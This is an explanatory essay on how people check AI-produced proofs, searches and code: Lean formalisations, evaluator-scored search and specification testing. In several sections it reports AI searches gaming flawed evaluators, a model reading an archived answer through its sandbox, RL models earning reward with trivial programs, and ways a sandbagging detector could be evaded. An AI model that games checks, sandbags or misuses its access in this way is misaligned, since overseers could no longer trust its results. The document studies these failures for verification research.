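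The study also contains a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator for every possible text, but a person can still compare one paper with one file, and a model can help. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which bound worried them and asked for discrepancies, it described the changes to the bound and its proof in about three minutes.

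### The 722 manuscripts

In the January discussion, the Lean user Jason Rute worried about "the little theorems" that would never get much attention from experts. He wasn't worried about a fake solution to a Millennium problem, because experts would examine it immediately. Nine months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts together, in 372 groups of related results.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers. Mint reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. So 17 papers, or about 2%, were withdrawn or revised within a day. This is a lower bound on the error rate, since nobody can check hundreds of research papers in a day.

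About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science (2026). Counts differ, though. In Information Age (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee counts 300 main results, well above DeMillo and Lipton's 162 manuscripts. Where a result has no formalisation, the judge has only the prose, and Lee writes that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

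When a result has a Lean proof, a reviewer only has to read the theorem statement and its definitions. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but each result still needs a reader who knows both Lean and the field. One commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) wrote, "unless you know lean, you don’t know what you have formalized". OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs and to support workshops where researchers can examine the results.

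### Yang–Mills and the committee

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the existence part, with a written version of 1,147 pages. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the announcement, which dates the written proof to 9 September and the finished formalisation to 16 October.

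OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, who withheld it while they checked it. An advisory group of mathematicians called for its immediate release. On 3 November the five said their task was to check that the Lean definitions and problem statements match the standard ones and that the formal and written treatments agree. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

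On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) released the rest of their material in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, marking each item as unassessed. The paper gives the clearest account so far of what checking a theorem by its statement involves. In their view, the difficulty lies in deciding if OpenAI had really proved what it said it had. OpenAI had put forward a formal theorem by which others could judge its claim, but they found the first version "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

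The judges, five specialists who couldn't follow the proof, still found a fault in the specification and fixed it. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the problem. Someone without their knowledge would have accepted the weaker theorem, because its proof was valid.

Peter Woit, who writes about mathematical physics at Columbia University, argues that even the stronger version doesn't count. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official problem description, which excludes existence proofs by compactness unless other techniques establish properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has at least one limit without showing much about that limit. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite sublist that approaches some value, but this fact doesn't identify the value. Woit argues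 that OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense and that calling it part of the Millennium problem is "extremely misleading". Mint reports that the committee judged the proof to satisfy the existence part. Edward Witten, who wrote the description with Jaffe, called the proof a "very important milestone" but thinks the mass gap is probably still far off.

No kernel can settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what the problem asks for. OpenAI's claims about other theories have weaker support. It announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. The committee has not finished assessing that material.

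### A statement written in advance

The Riemann hypothesis caused much less trouble. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November that he had developed with Claude's help. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities stated that it is correct.

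They could do this quickly because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda and another checker accepted the whole export. The definition is short. It states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it excludes the point 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

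The generator therefore could not influence the statement it had to prove. Yang–Mills theory had no such definition in Mathlib, so OpenAI proposed one and the committee had to repair it. Most new results similarly lack an existing formal statement, since a conjecture can't be formalised before someone thinks of it. The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

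### What a proof is worth to someone who can't follow it

Anyone can use a correct theorem without knowing why it holds. Other formal proofs can cite it, and mathematicians can stop trying to disprove it. Lance Fortnow, who writes *Computational Complexity*, notes that researchers now also use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation.

A kernel's check doesn't establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on the physicist Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI turned to the problem after hearing about their progress. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher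 Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

A result's importance may also depend on more than its truth. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments, and Witten doubts that the existence proof will change how they work. For Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster expects the value to come from deeper insight, which could give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows and lead to better models of turbulence.

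That requires understanding the proof, and so far mathematicians understand little of it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe that the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned almost nothing from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up the advisory group, which helps review and publish results but has no say in how fast the company pursues them. The group called for the release of the Yang–Mills material a month before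 the committee released it.

Explanations of a formal proof can come after the proof itself. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the mathematics in the Riemann proof, and other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the Yang–Mills code within hours of its appearance. But an explanation that a model derives from Lean code is another translation, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would have to check whether it matches the code. Readers who can follow the explanation can at least judge its argument for themselves, although the kernel's check doesn't cover it.

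## Discoveries certified by a scoring program

The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof had to repair a formal statement before the kernel's check meant anything. Some mathematical results can be stated in a few lines of code, because the result is an object that anyone can inspect. If someone claims that twelve equal spheres can all touch a thirteenth, they can give the positions, and a short program can measure the distances. Language models now search for such objects, and a program called an evaluator automatically scores each candidate.

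### How the search works

Google DeepMind's FunSearch established the method in 2023. A language model repeatedly rewrote one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, a program scored each version, and the best versions went back to the model as examples. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for large sets of points with no three on a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025), can rewrite whole files in any programming language and needs thousands of model calls, whereas FunSearch needed millions.

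1. A person writes the evaluator and a first program, which can be trivial.
2. The system draws a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the first program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the system returns to step 2, favouring programs that scored well.

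For most mathematical problems, the program searches for the object rather than writing it down directly, and it has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best one found so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce millions of quick attempts.

The generator doesn't have to be reliable, because the evaluator rejects its failures. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that runs with only an expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model added variety. On one problem, many runs of the cheapest model beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars.

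### The 593 points in eleven dimensions

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether it was 12 or 13, and a proof came more than two centuries later.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*. Each outer sphere corresponds to a point at distance 1 from the centre, and the inner product of any two of these points (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) must be at most 1/2. For points at distance 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so any two directions must differ by at least 60 degrees.

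Points at distance 1 usually have coordinates with square roots in them, which a computer rounds. According to *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, AlphaEvolve avoided this with an integer formulation. If the points have whole-number coordinates, they can lie at any distance from the centre, since only their directions matter. The cosine of the angle between *x* and *y* is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Squaring removes the square roots, and the condition becomes a comparison of whole numbers. A checker can be this short:

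```
def is_kissing(points):
    for x, y in combinations(points, 2):
        d = dot(x, y)
        if d > 0 and 4*d*d > dot(x, x) * dot(y, y):
            return False
    return True
```

In three dimensions, take the 12 points that have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. The points (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have inner product 1, and each has inner product 2 with itself. Since 4 is not greater than 2 × 2, the pair passes, and the two spheres just touch. The program checks all 66 pairs this way.

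AlphaEvolve found 593 points in 11 dimensions. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that the best human construction, by Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University, had 592. The 593 points form 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs, and checking them takes a few million multiplications, which a laptop does in seconds. Someone who knows nothing about 11-dimensional geometry can run the scoring program and be sure that 593 spheres fit, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found the arrangement.

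But the program above is missing a check. A point whose coordinates are all zero has an inner product of 0 with every other point, so it always passes. A search could add a million copies of it and report a kissing number of more than a million. The origin has no direction, so it doesn't correspond to any sphere, and one more line of code would reject it. A person reading the code might not notice the omission, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest would soon come across it.

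### How often the search succeeds, and how it cheats

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved it in several, but they give no percentages. They also describe the cases where it fell short. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

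They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. It happened on the first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. A function's score is its smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians have proved that no function can score above 0.411. But the evaluator estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

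A curve could get a falsely high score by dropping to zero exactly where the evaluator measures it. The estimated area would then be close to zero however high the curve rises in between, and dividing by it would give a huge score. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. The area of such a function is a simple sum. The overlap changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so its lowest value always falls at one of those shifts. The evaluator can therefore calculate the score exactly.

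The researchers noticed the cheating because a theorem showed the scores were impossible. If the search had cheated only slightly, on a problem without such a theorem, the result might have looked like a modest new record.

Other loopholes arose when an evaluator tested a condition at a limited number of points, although it had to hold at infinitely many. If a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks 1,000 points, the function can dip below zero between them. When a cheap language model provided part of the verdict, the search could also exploit that model's mistakes.

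### Exact answers and near misses

How much a record score proves depends on what the evaluator computes.

| What the evaluator computes | Example | What a record score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exact condition | Whole-number coordinates of 593 points | The record has fallen, provided that the evaluator tests the whole condition |
| A number within a tolerance | Overlaps between spheres that add up to almost nothing | There is probably an exact solution nearby |
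| A proxy, which stands in for the real goal | Errors on a set of test prompts | The candidate did well on those prompts |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result outside geometry, which belongs in the first row, is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The method forms 48 products, each a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries of the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. The method is correct for every pair of matrices if the weights satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, the second and the answer. The search works with rounded decimals, so the evaluator first moves every weight to the nearest whole or half number, which lets it check that the equations hold exactly.

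For the kissing problem, the search also needed a score for arrangements that were not quite valid. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and added up how far each pair overlapped. A total of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but rounding usually prevents the computer from reaching zero. They reduced the total to below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one.

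The proof matters because numbers can nearly satisfy an equation that has no exact solution nearby. For example, the two sides of 1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹² agree in their first nine digits, so an evaluator with a tolerance of one part in a billion would accept the equation. But it is false, because 1841 is odd and the other two numbers are even, which makes the left side odd and the right side even. Other positive integers would not work either, since Fermat's Last Theorem rules out every equation of this form.

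AlphaEvolve's record in 11 dimensions lasted 11 months. By 11 April 2026, AI agents on EinsteinArena, a platform where agents build on each other's solutions, had found an arrangement of 604 spheres. According to Together AI, which built the platform, one agent found the arrangement and others cut the total overlap from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The agents then rounded each coordinate to the whole number it was approaching, such as 1.9999… to 2. After this rounding, a checker like the one above could determine whether the arrangement was valid.

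Tolerances also make small improvements hard to compare. *GigaEvo* reports a circle packing with radii that add up to 2.636, more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635. But Novikov and colleagues also give AlphaEvolve's total as 2.6358, which rounds to 2.636, so at this precision the two results could be the same packing.

A pairwise check also becomes impractical for the largest constructions. Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University used a system of AI agents to improve the best known arrangements in 19 different dimensions. The one in dimension 55 has 53,301,140 points, or about 1.4 quadrillion pairs. They certify such results with arguments about lattices and codes, plus smaller finite checks. In dimension 25, where the coordinates aren't whole numbers, they use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outwards. If the upper limit of an inner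 product is at most 1/2, the true value is too. These methods are as rigorous as the short program, but the same AI system carried out the mathematical analysis and the checks. Anyone who wants to confirm the results has to follow the arguments as well as run the code.

### Errors in the evaluation itself

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado et al., 2026) applies evaluator-guided search to spacecraft control. In one problem, a spacecraft has to dock without exceeding a speed limit, and the score is a guaranteed upper limit on docking time. A language model proposes numbers for a control law together with a certificate.

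The certificate is a formula that works like a measure of energy, equal to zero when the spacecraft has docked and positive in every other state. If every step of the control law reduces this quantity by at least a fixed share, the spacecraft must reach its target, and the share limits how long that can take. The evaluator has to confirm that certain expressions are positive for all possible positions and speeds. Testing many cases would not prove this, so the evaluator rewrites each expression as a weighted sum of squares. For example, 2*a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² equals 2(*a* + *b*/2)² + *b*²/2, which is positive unless *a* and *b* are both zero. If any square has a negative or zero weight, the evaluator rejects the candidate. The check takes milliseconds.

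The evaluator does this with exact fractions, because rounding can change a guarantee. Suppose a craft moves 0.1 metres per step and has to travel more than 0.3 metres. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a program reports that three steps are enough. In fractions, three steps give exactly 3/10, so the craft needs a fourth. A search that tries thousands of candidates for the shortest guaranteed time will favour those that gain a step from rounding.

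A third problem concerns how a spacecraft turns. Exact checks were impractical during the search, so the evaluator guided it with rounded arithmetic, and the researchers rechecked each run's best design in exact arithmetic. They also produced Lean proofs for the best run of each method.

Exact arithmetic does not help if the equations of motion are wrong. The pursuit problem, in which one spacecraft chases another, used a simple rule for motion called Euler's method. This rule uses the speed at the start of each step, so a craft that accelerates from rest at 1 metre per second squared has not moved after a one-second step, when in reality it would have moved half a metre. When Jain and colleagues switched to a rule that gets this right, their ranking of the best pursuit designs no longer held. The theorems about those designs were still true, but they relied on a slightly wrong model of the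 spacecraft's motion. The kernel could not catch this error because, as the paper notes, it "cannot check intent".

The evaluator also needs protection from the generator. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues let a language model run the whole search, and one of the systems read an archived answer when its sandbox allowed it. An exact evaluator would accept a copied answer because it is correct, but the score would not measure how well the system searches.

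### When the score is a proxy

A control law that does well in simulation may still fail from a starting position the simulation never tried. In a docking experiment, Jain and colleagues ranked designs by their simulated cost and reserved half of the surviving places for designs with a valid certificate. New certified designs appeared in every run with the reserved places and in none without them. The researchers then searched for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the runs without reserved places and found them for two. The others may still be safe, because a safe controller can lack a certificate of the required form, but the simulation could not show whether they were.

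Another weakness of benchmark scores is that the longer the search, the more the best score tends to overstate a program's true quality. Suppose 1,000 programs all have a true score of 0.50, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). The best of them will score around 0.66, but on fresh data it will score about 0.50. An exact certificate does not have this problem, since the best of a million valid arrangements is still valid.

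Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in EPOCH, a search system from Zhejiang University that has no connection with Epoch AI. On 12 tasks that involve speeding up algorithms, EPOCH's average score was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the best competing system. The researchers then froze the programs and ran them on test inputs that the search had not used. On the seven tasks they tested this way, EPOCH's average lead over the same competitor was 0.04. On one of them, EPOCH had led during the search but scored 0.27 lower than the competitor on the new inputs. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so the drop in the average lead from 0.12 to 0.04 can't all be attributed to the search overfitting its score.

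In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search scored each probe on a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms. They ran it early in the project, with weights that differed from the ones they later chose, so the score was a proxy for their final measure, which was itself a proxy for stopping real attackers.

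Their final test covered nine types of error, and its prompts differed from those used for training and tuning. Four of the nine appeared only in the final test, including attacks in very long prompts and known ways of tricking the model. Testing on new kinds of prompts mattered because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One of the AlphaEvolve designs outperformed the other probes in more than 95% of random resamplings of the data. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. A fixed set of test prompts can't include attacks that people have yet to invent.

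Many everyday tasks, such as reorganising a folder of files, have no existing evaluator. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, had a Claude model write one for each of 30 such tasks, along with examples of correct and incorrect results to test it on. A separate checker, written by people, agreed with the new evaluators on all 141 of these examples and on 113 of 122 results that AI agents produced later. In the other nine cases, the evaluators rejected six correct results and accepted three wrong ones.

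All three wrong results came from the weaker of two agents and made up 14% of the 21 results that the evaluators accepted from it. All 30 accepted from the stronger agent were correct. The evaluators still helped the weaker agent, which went from 6 correct tasks to 18 when it used them to improve its way of working. Li and colleagues then fixed the three errors, but they needed the human-written checker to identify them and a correct result from the stronger agent to see what was missing.

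### Questions that one object can't answer

The 604 points prove that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 604, and a separate proof shows that it is at most 868. No arrangement can lower that upper bound, because doing so requires an argument about every possible arrangement, and the evaluator checks only the one it is given.

A discovered object can settle a question when it matches a known limit. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible, with no three rows and three columns crossing only at ones. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, a program can test all 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns. The search found a valid grid with 116 ones, and other mathematicians had already proved that more is impossible,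 so 116 is the exact answer. The search also settled two other sizes, at a cost of less than $30 each.

For another 41 sizes, the search produced only a lower limit. Bhan and colleagues suggest that many of these limits may be the best possible. When they ran the search on seven sizes whose exact answers were already known, it reached the answer in four. Seven cases are few, but the three misses suggest that some of the 41 limits could be improved.

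A scoring program also can't prove that a pattern holds in infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in number systems built on a prime number. They wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, but the scoring program could test only some of them. Another AI system, Deep Think, then proposed a proof that the construction always works. In one three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, translated this proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

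Epoch AI's Erdős problems start at that point, since a model's answer counts only if a proof checker accepts its proof. But a proof checker gives no partial credit, so it rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. AlphaEvolve can gradually reduce the overlap between spheres, but Georgiev and colleagues found that it sometimes struggles when a problem lacks a score that rises gradually as the solution improves.

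AlphaEvolve has also improved a result on one of Erdős's questions, the minimum overlap problem, which asks for the value of a certain constant. The search lowered the best upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, closing about 0.15% of the gap to the best lower bound, 0.379005. Yang and colleagues improved the kissing-number record by one point in dimensions 25 and 27.

The evaluator does not measure how much a record matters. Mathematicians may have most valued a result that set no lasting record. For the Nikodym problem, a relative of the Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found a promising but complicated construction. The researchers simplified it by hand into a better one, which became the basis of a separate paper by Tao. In complexity theory, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* reports that structures from AlphaEvolve led to a stronger limit on how well any efficient algorithm can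 approximate MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into four parts with as many links as possible between them.

The evaluator's author also decides what the search will look for. In another geometric problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster progress than the more obvious score, the number of touching pairs. For some problems, a natural-looking score drew the search towards trivial solutions that the researchers didn't want. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, even though running the evaluator took no expertise.

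## Designing a check when the judge does not know what to check

The mathematicians who benefited most from AlphaEvolve knew their problems well enough to decide what the evaluator should measure. A judge who understands less than the generator has to make the same decision with less knowledge of the problem.

Suppose two hospitals merge, and a manager asks a model for a program that combines their patient lists. She can't write such a program, but she can run it. She confirms that it doesn't crash, that no patient disappears, and that 200 people she knows to be on both lists each end up with one record. But she doesn't know how the program decides that two records belong to the same person. Because many old records contain only a first initial, it combines records when the first initial, surname and date of birth match. The twins Anna and Alice Weber now share a record, so doctors will see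 Anna's allergies when they treat Alice.

One test with a pair of twins would have exposed the fault. The manager could have run it and understood the result, but she had no reason to think of twins. A tool runs only the checks someone chooses, and for some outputs only the stronger system can identify the check that would expose a fault. More computing power doesn't help, since a million test records without twins would all come out right. The theorems about weak verifiers avoid this difficulty by assuming that the judge already has a description of the computation.

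### Whether tools remove the limit or only move it

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that tools extend what people can check but don't remove the limit. They imagine a time when people can no longer write questions that are hard enough, confirm the reference answers, assess a whole solution, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. A person with a tool still has to operate it correctly, interpret its output and trust its implementation. They expect this to become more work than anyone can manage as solutions get longer.

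Formal proof is one possible solution when the judge does not know what to check, but it faces three objections. Many tasks resist formalisation, the specification may be wrong, and a proof too long to read leaves people trusting the AI that wrote it. The third objection is mistaken, because a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof of any length, so people need not trust its author. The first has weakened within mathematics. Marro and colleagues write that formalising a proof often takes more effort than finding it, but OpenAI's model formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in about a fifth of the time it took to find it. Outside mathematics, the first objection still holds for most tasks.

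The objection about specifications is the strongest, and it applies to programs of any length. Even if the hospital's program were 50 lines long, the manager couldn't define "the same person" precisely enough for a computer to test.

### Experts who had to find out what they wanted

Even people who know a subject well have trouble stating a check. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied how mathematicians set up problems for AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind. In-house experts worked hard for many months to find formulations that led the search to valid solutions. The developers built those lessons into an assistant that drafts the setup and a second model that looks for known loopholes.

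Eleven outside mathematicians then used the improved system for three months and started more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each. They typically gave a loose description, tested it, ran a short search, and restarted with a revised description. The count covers many different problems, so it doesn't show how many attempts one problem needs.

One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search could not improve gradually because the score rewarded only complete solutions. Partial credit would have helped, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

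The second model also missed loopholes. One search defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians could look at pictures of the constructions and often knew roughly what answer to expect, but a judge without that knowledge would have seen only a rising score.

### The stronger model writes the check

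The judge can ask the stronger model for the check as well as the answer.

1. The judge states the question in ordinary language.
2. The stronger model turns it into a program or a formal specification.
3. The judge audits the check, perhaps with another model's help.
4. The judge runs the check.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an assistant that designs checks for questions about AI models. One such question is whether a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse when it believes someone is testing it. The assistant's program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]". Qwen3-32B rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports sandbagging.

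A judge can read the program in a minute and still miss ways it could go wrong. If the model recognises tests without the label, both sets of replies will be equally poor and the gap will be zero. If it sandbags by adding security holes that Qwen3-32B can't see, the ratings won't drop. The threshold also ignores a drop of one point. Transluce limits its claim to questions that people can define well, and a judge who can't spot these problems can't tell whether the program defines the question well.

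A prompt in *VeriEquivBench* (2025) contains a useful audit question: how little code would satisfy the specification? If the specification only requires a result within a range, any value in that range passes. Suppose the hospital's model proposes checking that every old record ends up in exactly one new record. A program that merges no records passes, and so does one that puts every patient into a single record. The manager can see this without knowing anything about matching names. The question is less useful when the check has only a small gap, because the simplest program that passes then looks reasonable.

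### When one model writes the code and the specification

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested this on real software problems, writing formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a frame a thousand times too wide would pass. Leaving out part of the required behaviour in this way was the most common fault in specifications the model wrote itself.

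Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and 95.1% with a correct specification. It did no better than unaided when it had to write its own specification and prove its code against it. Part of the gain probably comes from the information in the correct specification, which the researchers' pipeline wrote using the known fix and the hidden tests.

Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit, but also that 92% of those from unresolved issues and 51% of those from resolved issues failed. The figures must be based on different counts, because the pass rate can't be 56% if more than half of each group failed. Either way, a large share of the specifications were faulty.

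Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, built 400 problems in four programming languages on which a model must write a specification and then code that meets it. They score the two separately because code can meet a specification that promises too little or excludes valid inputs. The hospital's program, for example, could be proved correct against a specification that covers only lists in which no two patients share a birthday. They found that the models' own specifications were a major bottleneck, but that a more complete specification doesn't necessarily lead to more verified programs, since it leaves more to prove.

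A generator rewarded for verified code can therefore benefit from a weak specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model in training earned the full reward with programs that returned a constant, because some specifications barely constrained the result. In other cases, the specification included a helper function that already solved the task, and the model called it.

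*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a partial defence in which someone other than the model supplies the specification, and the model must return it unchanged. This prevents tampering, but someone has to write a good specification first. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), the model writes the code and then writes the specification with that code in view. A further check compares each proven result with the original request. This check matters because a model that reads faulty code may treat the fault as intended, as Zhao and colleagues found with tests.

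### Testing the specification itself

Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever now that AI writes proofs. Ma and colleagues did this in several ways.

| Test of the specification | Good result | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the old, faulty code against it | The code fails | An example of the fault |
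| Check copies of the correct code, each with one small change | Nearly all fail | A correct program |
| Search for an input on which it disagrees with the repaired code | Nobody finds one | A correct program |
| Write a wrong program that satisfies it | Nobody succeeds | An inventive attacker who can recognise a wrong program |

They also fuzzed the assumptions that their proofs made about existing functions, which means they ran code on many generated inputs and rejected an assumption if any input violated it. But most of these tests need a correct program, which a judge facing a new problem doesn't have. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal request.

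*SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of deliberately wrong outputs that it rejects. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, a specification that only requires a result of at least 0 would accept almost any wrong answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) points out that when a task has several right answers, an output treated as wrong may be valid, so a good specification would lose marks for accepting it.

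If no source is reliable, the judge can compare several. Donaldson's group wrote a formal model of the control-flow rules in SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors. The rules in the official specification were confusing and sometimes contradicted what their designers had intended. The group compared the model with the specification, the test suites, an existing validation tool and the judgement of experts at Google. Every disagreement revealed a fault in at least one of them. The group fixed faults in the tests and the validator, and the model's simpler rules became part of the official specification. But the group needed the experts at Google to decide which source was at fault.

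Translating a request into a specification can reveal cases that people overlook. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid (2026) had a model write a formal specification from a software library's documentation and derive tests from the specification. These tests found a bug that tests written directly from the same documentation missed in all three runs. This is one bug in a small exploratory study.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

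A judge who can't tell how good a check is by reading it can test it on planted errors. The judge can make 30 copies of an output that people trust, put one error in each, run the check on all of them, and count how many errors it catches.

Suppose a check catches all 30 planted errors. If its miss rate on such errors is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰. That chance is 5% at *m* = 9.5% and lower at higher miss rates, so 9.5% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same answer, 10%.

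| Planted errors | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

A check that misses 10% of errors may not be good enough. If each wrong output contains one error and the check passes every correct output, acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 10. For a generator that is right 1% of the time, only about 9% of accepted outputs would be correct. Such a generator requires a check that passes at most one wrong output in 1,500, and showing that a check meets this standard would take about 4,500 planted errors without a miss.

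The bound applies to real errors only if they resemble the planted ones. Suppose a fifth of real errors are of a kind nobody thought to plant, like the twins, and the check misses all of them. Then catching 30 out of 30 planted errors shows only that the overall miss rate is below about 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095), and planting more errors cannot bring that bound below 20%. Zhao and colleagues also found that a test suite's score on planted bugs was a poor predictor of whether it would catch a particular real bug.

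If the judge plants the errors used to test a check, they are probably mistakes it already had in mind when it approved the check. The stronger model can think of others, but it could choose errors it knows the check will catch. If the check misses some errors and someone repairs it, the judge needs 30 new ones to retest it, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

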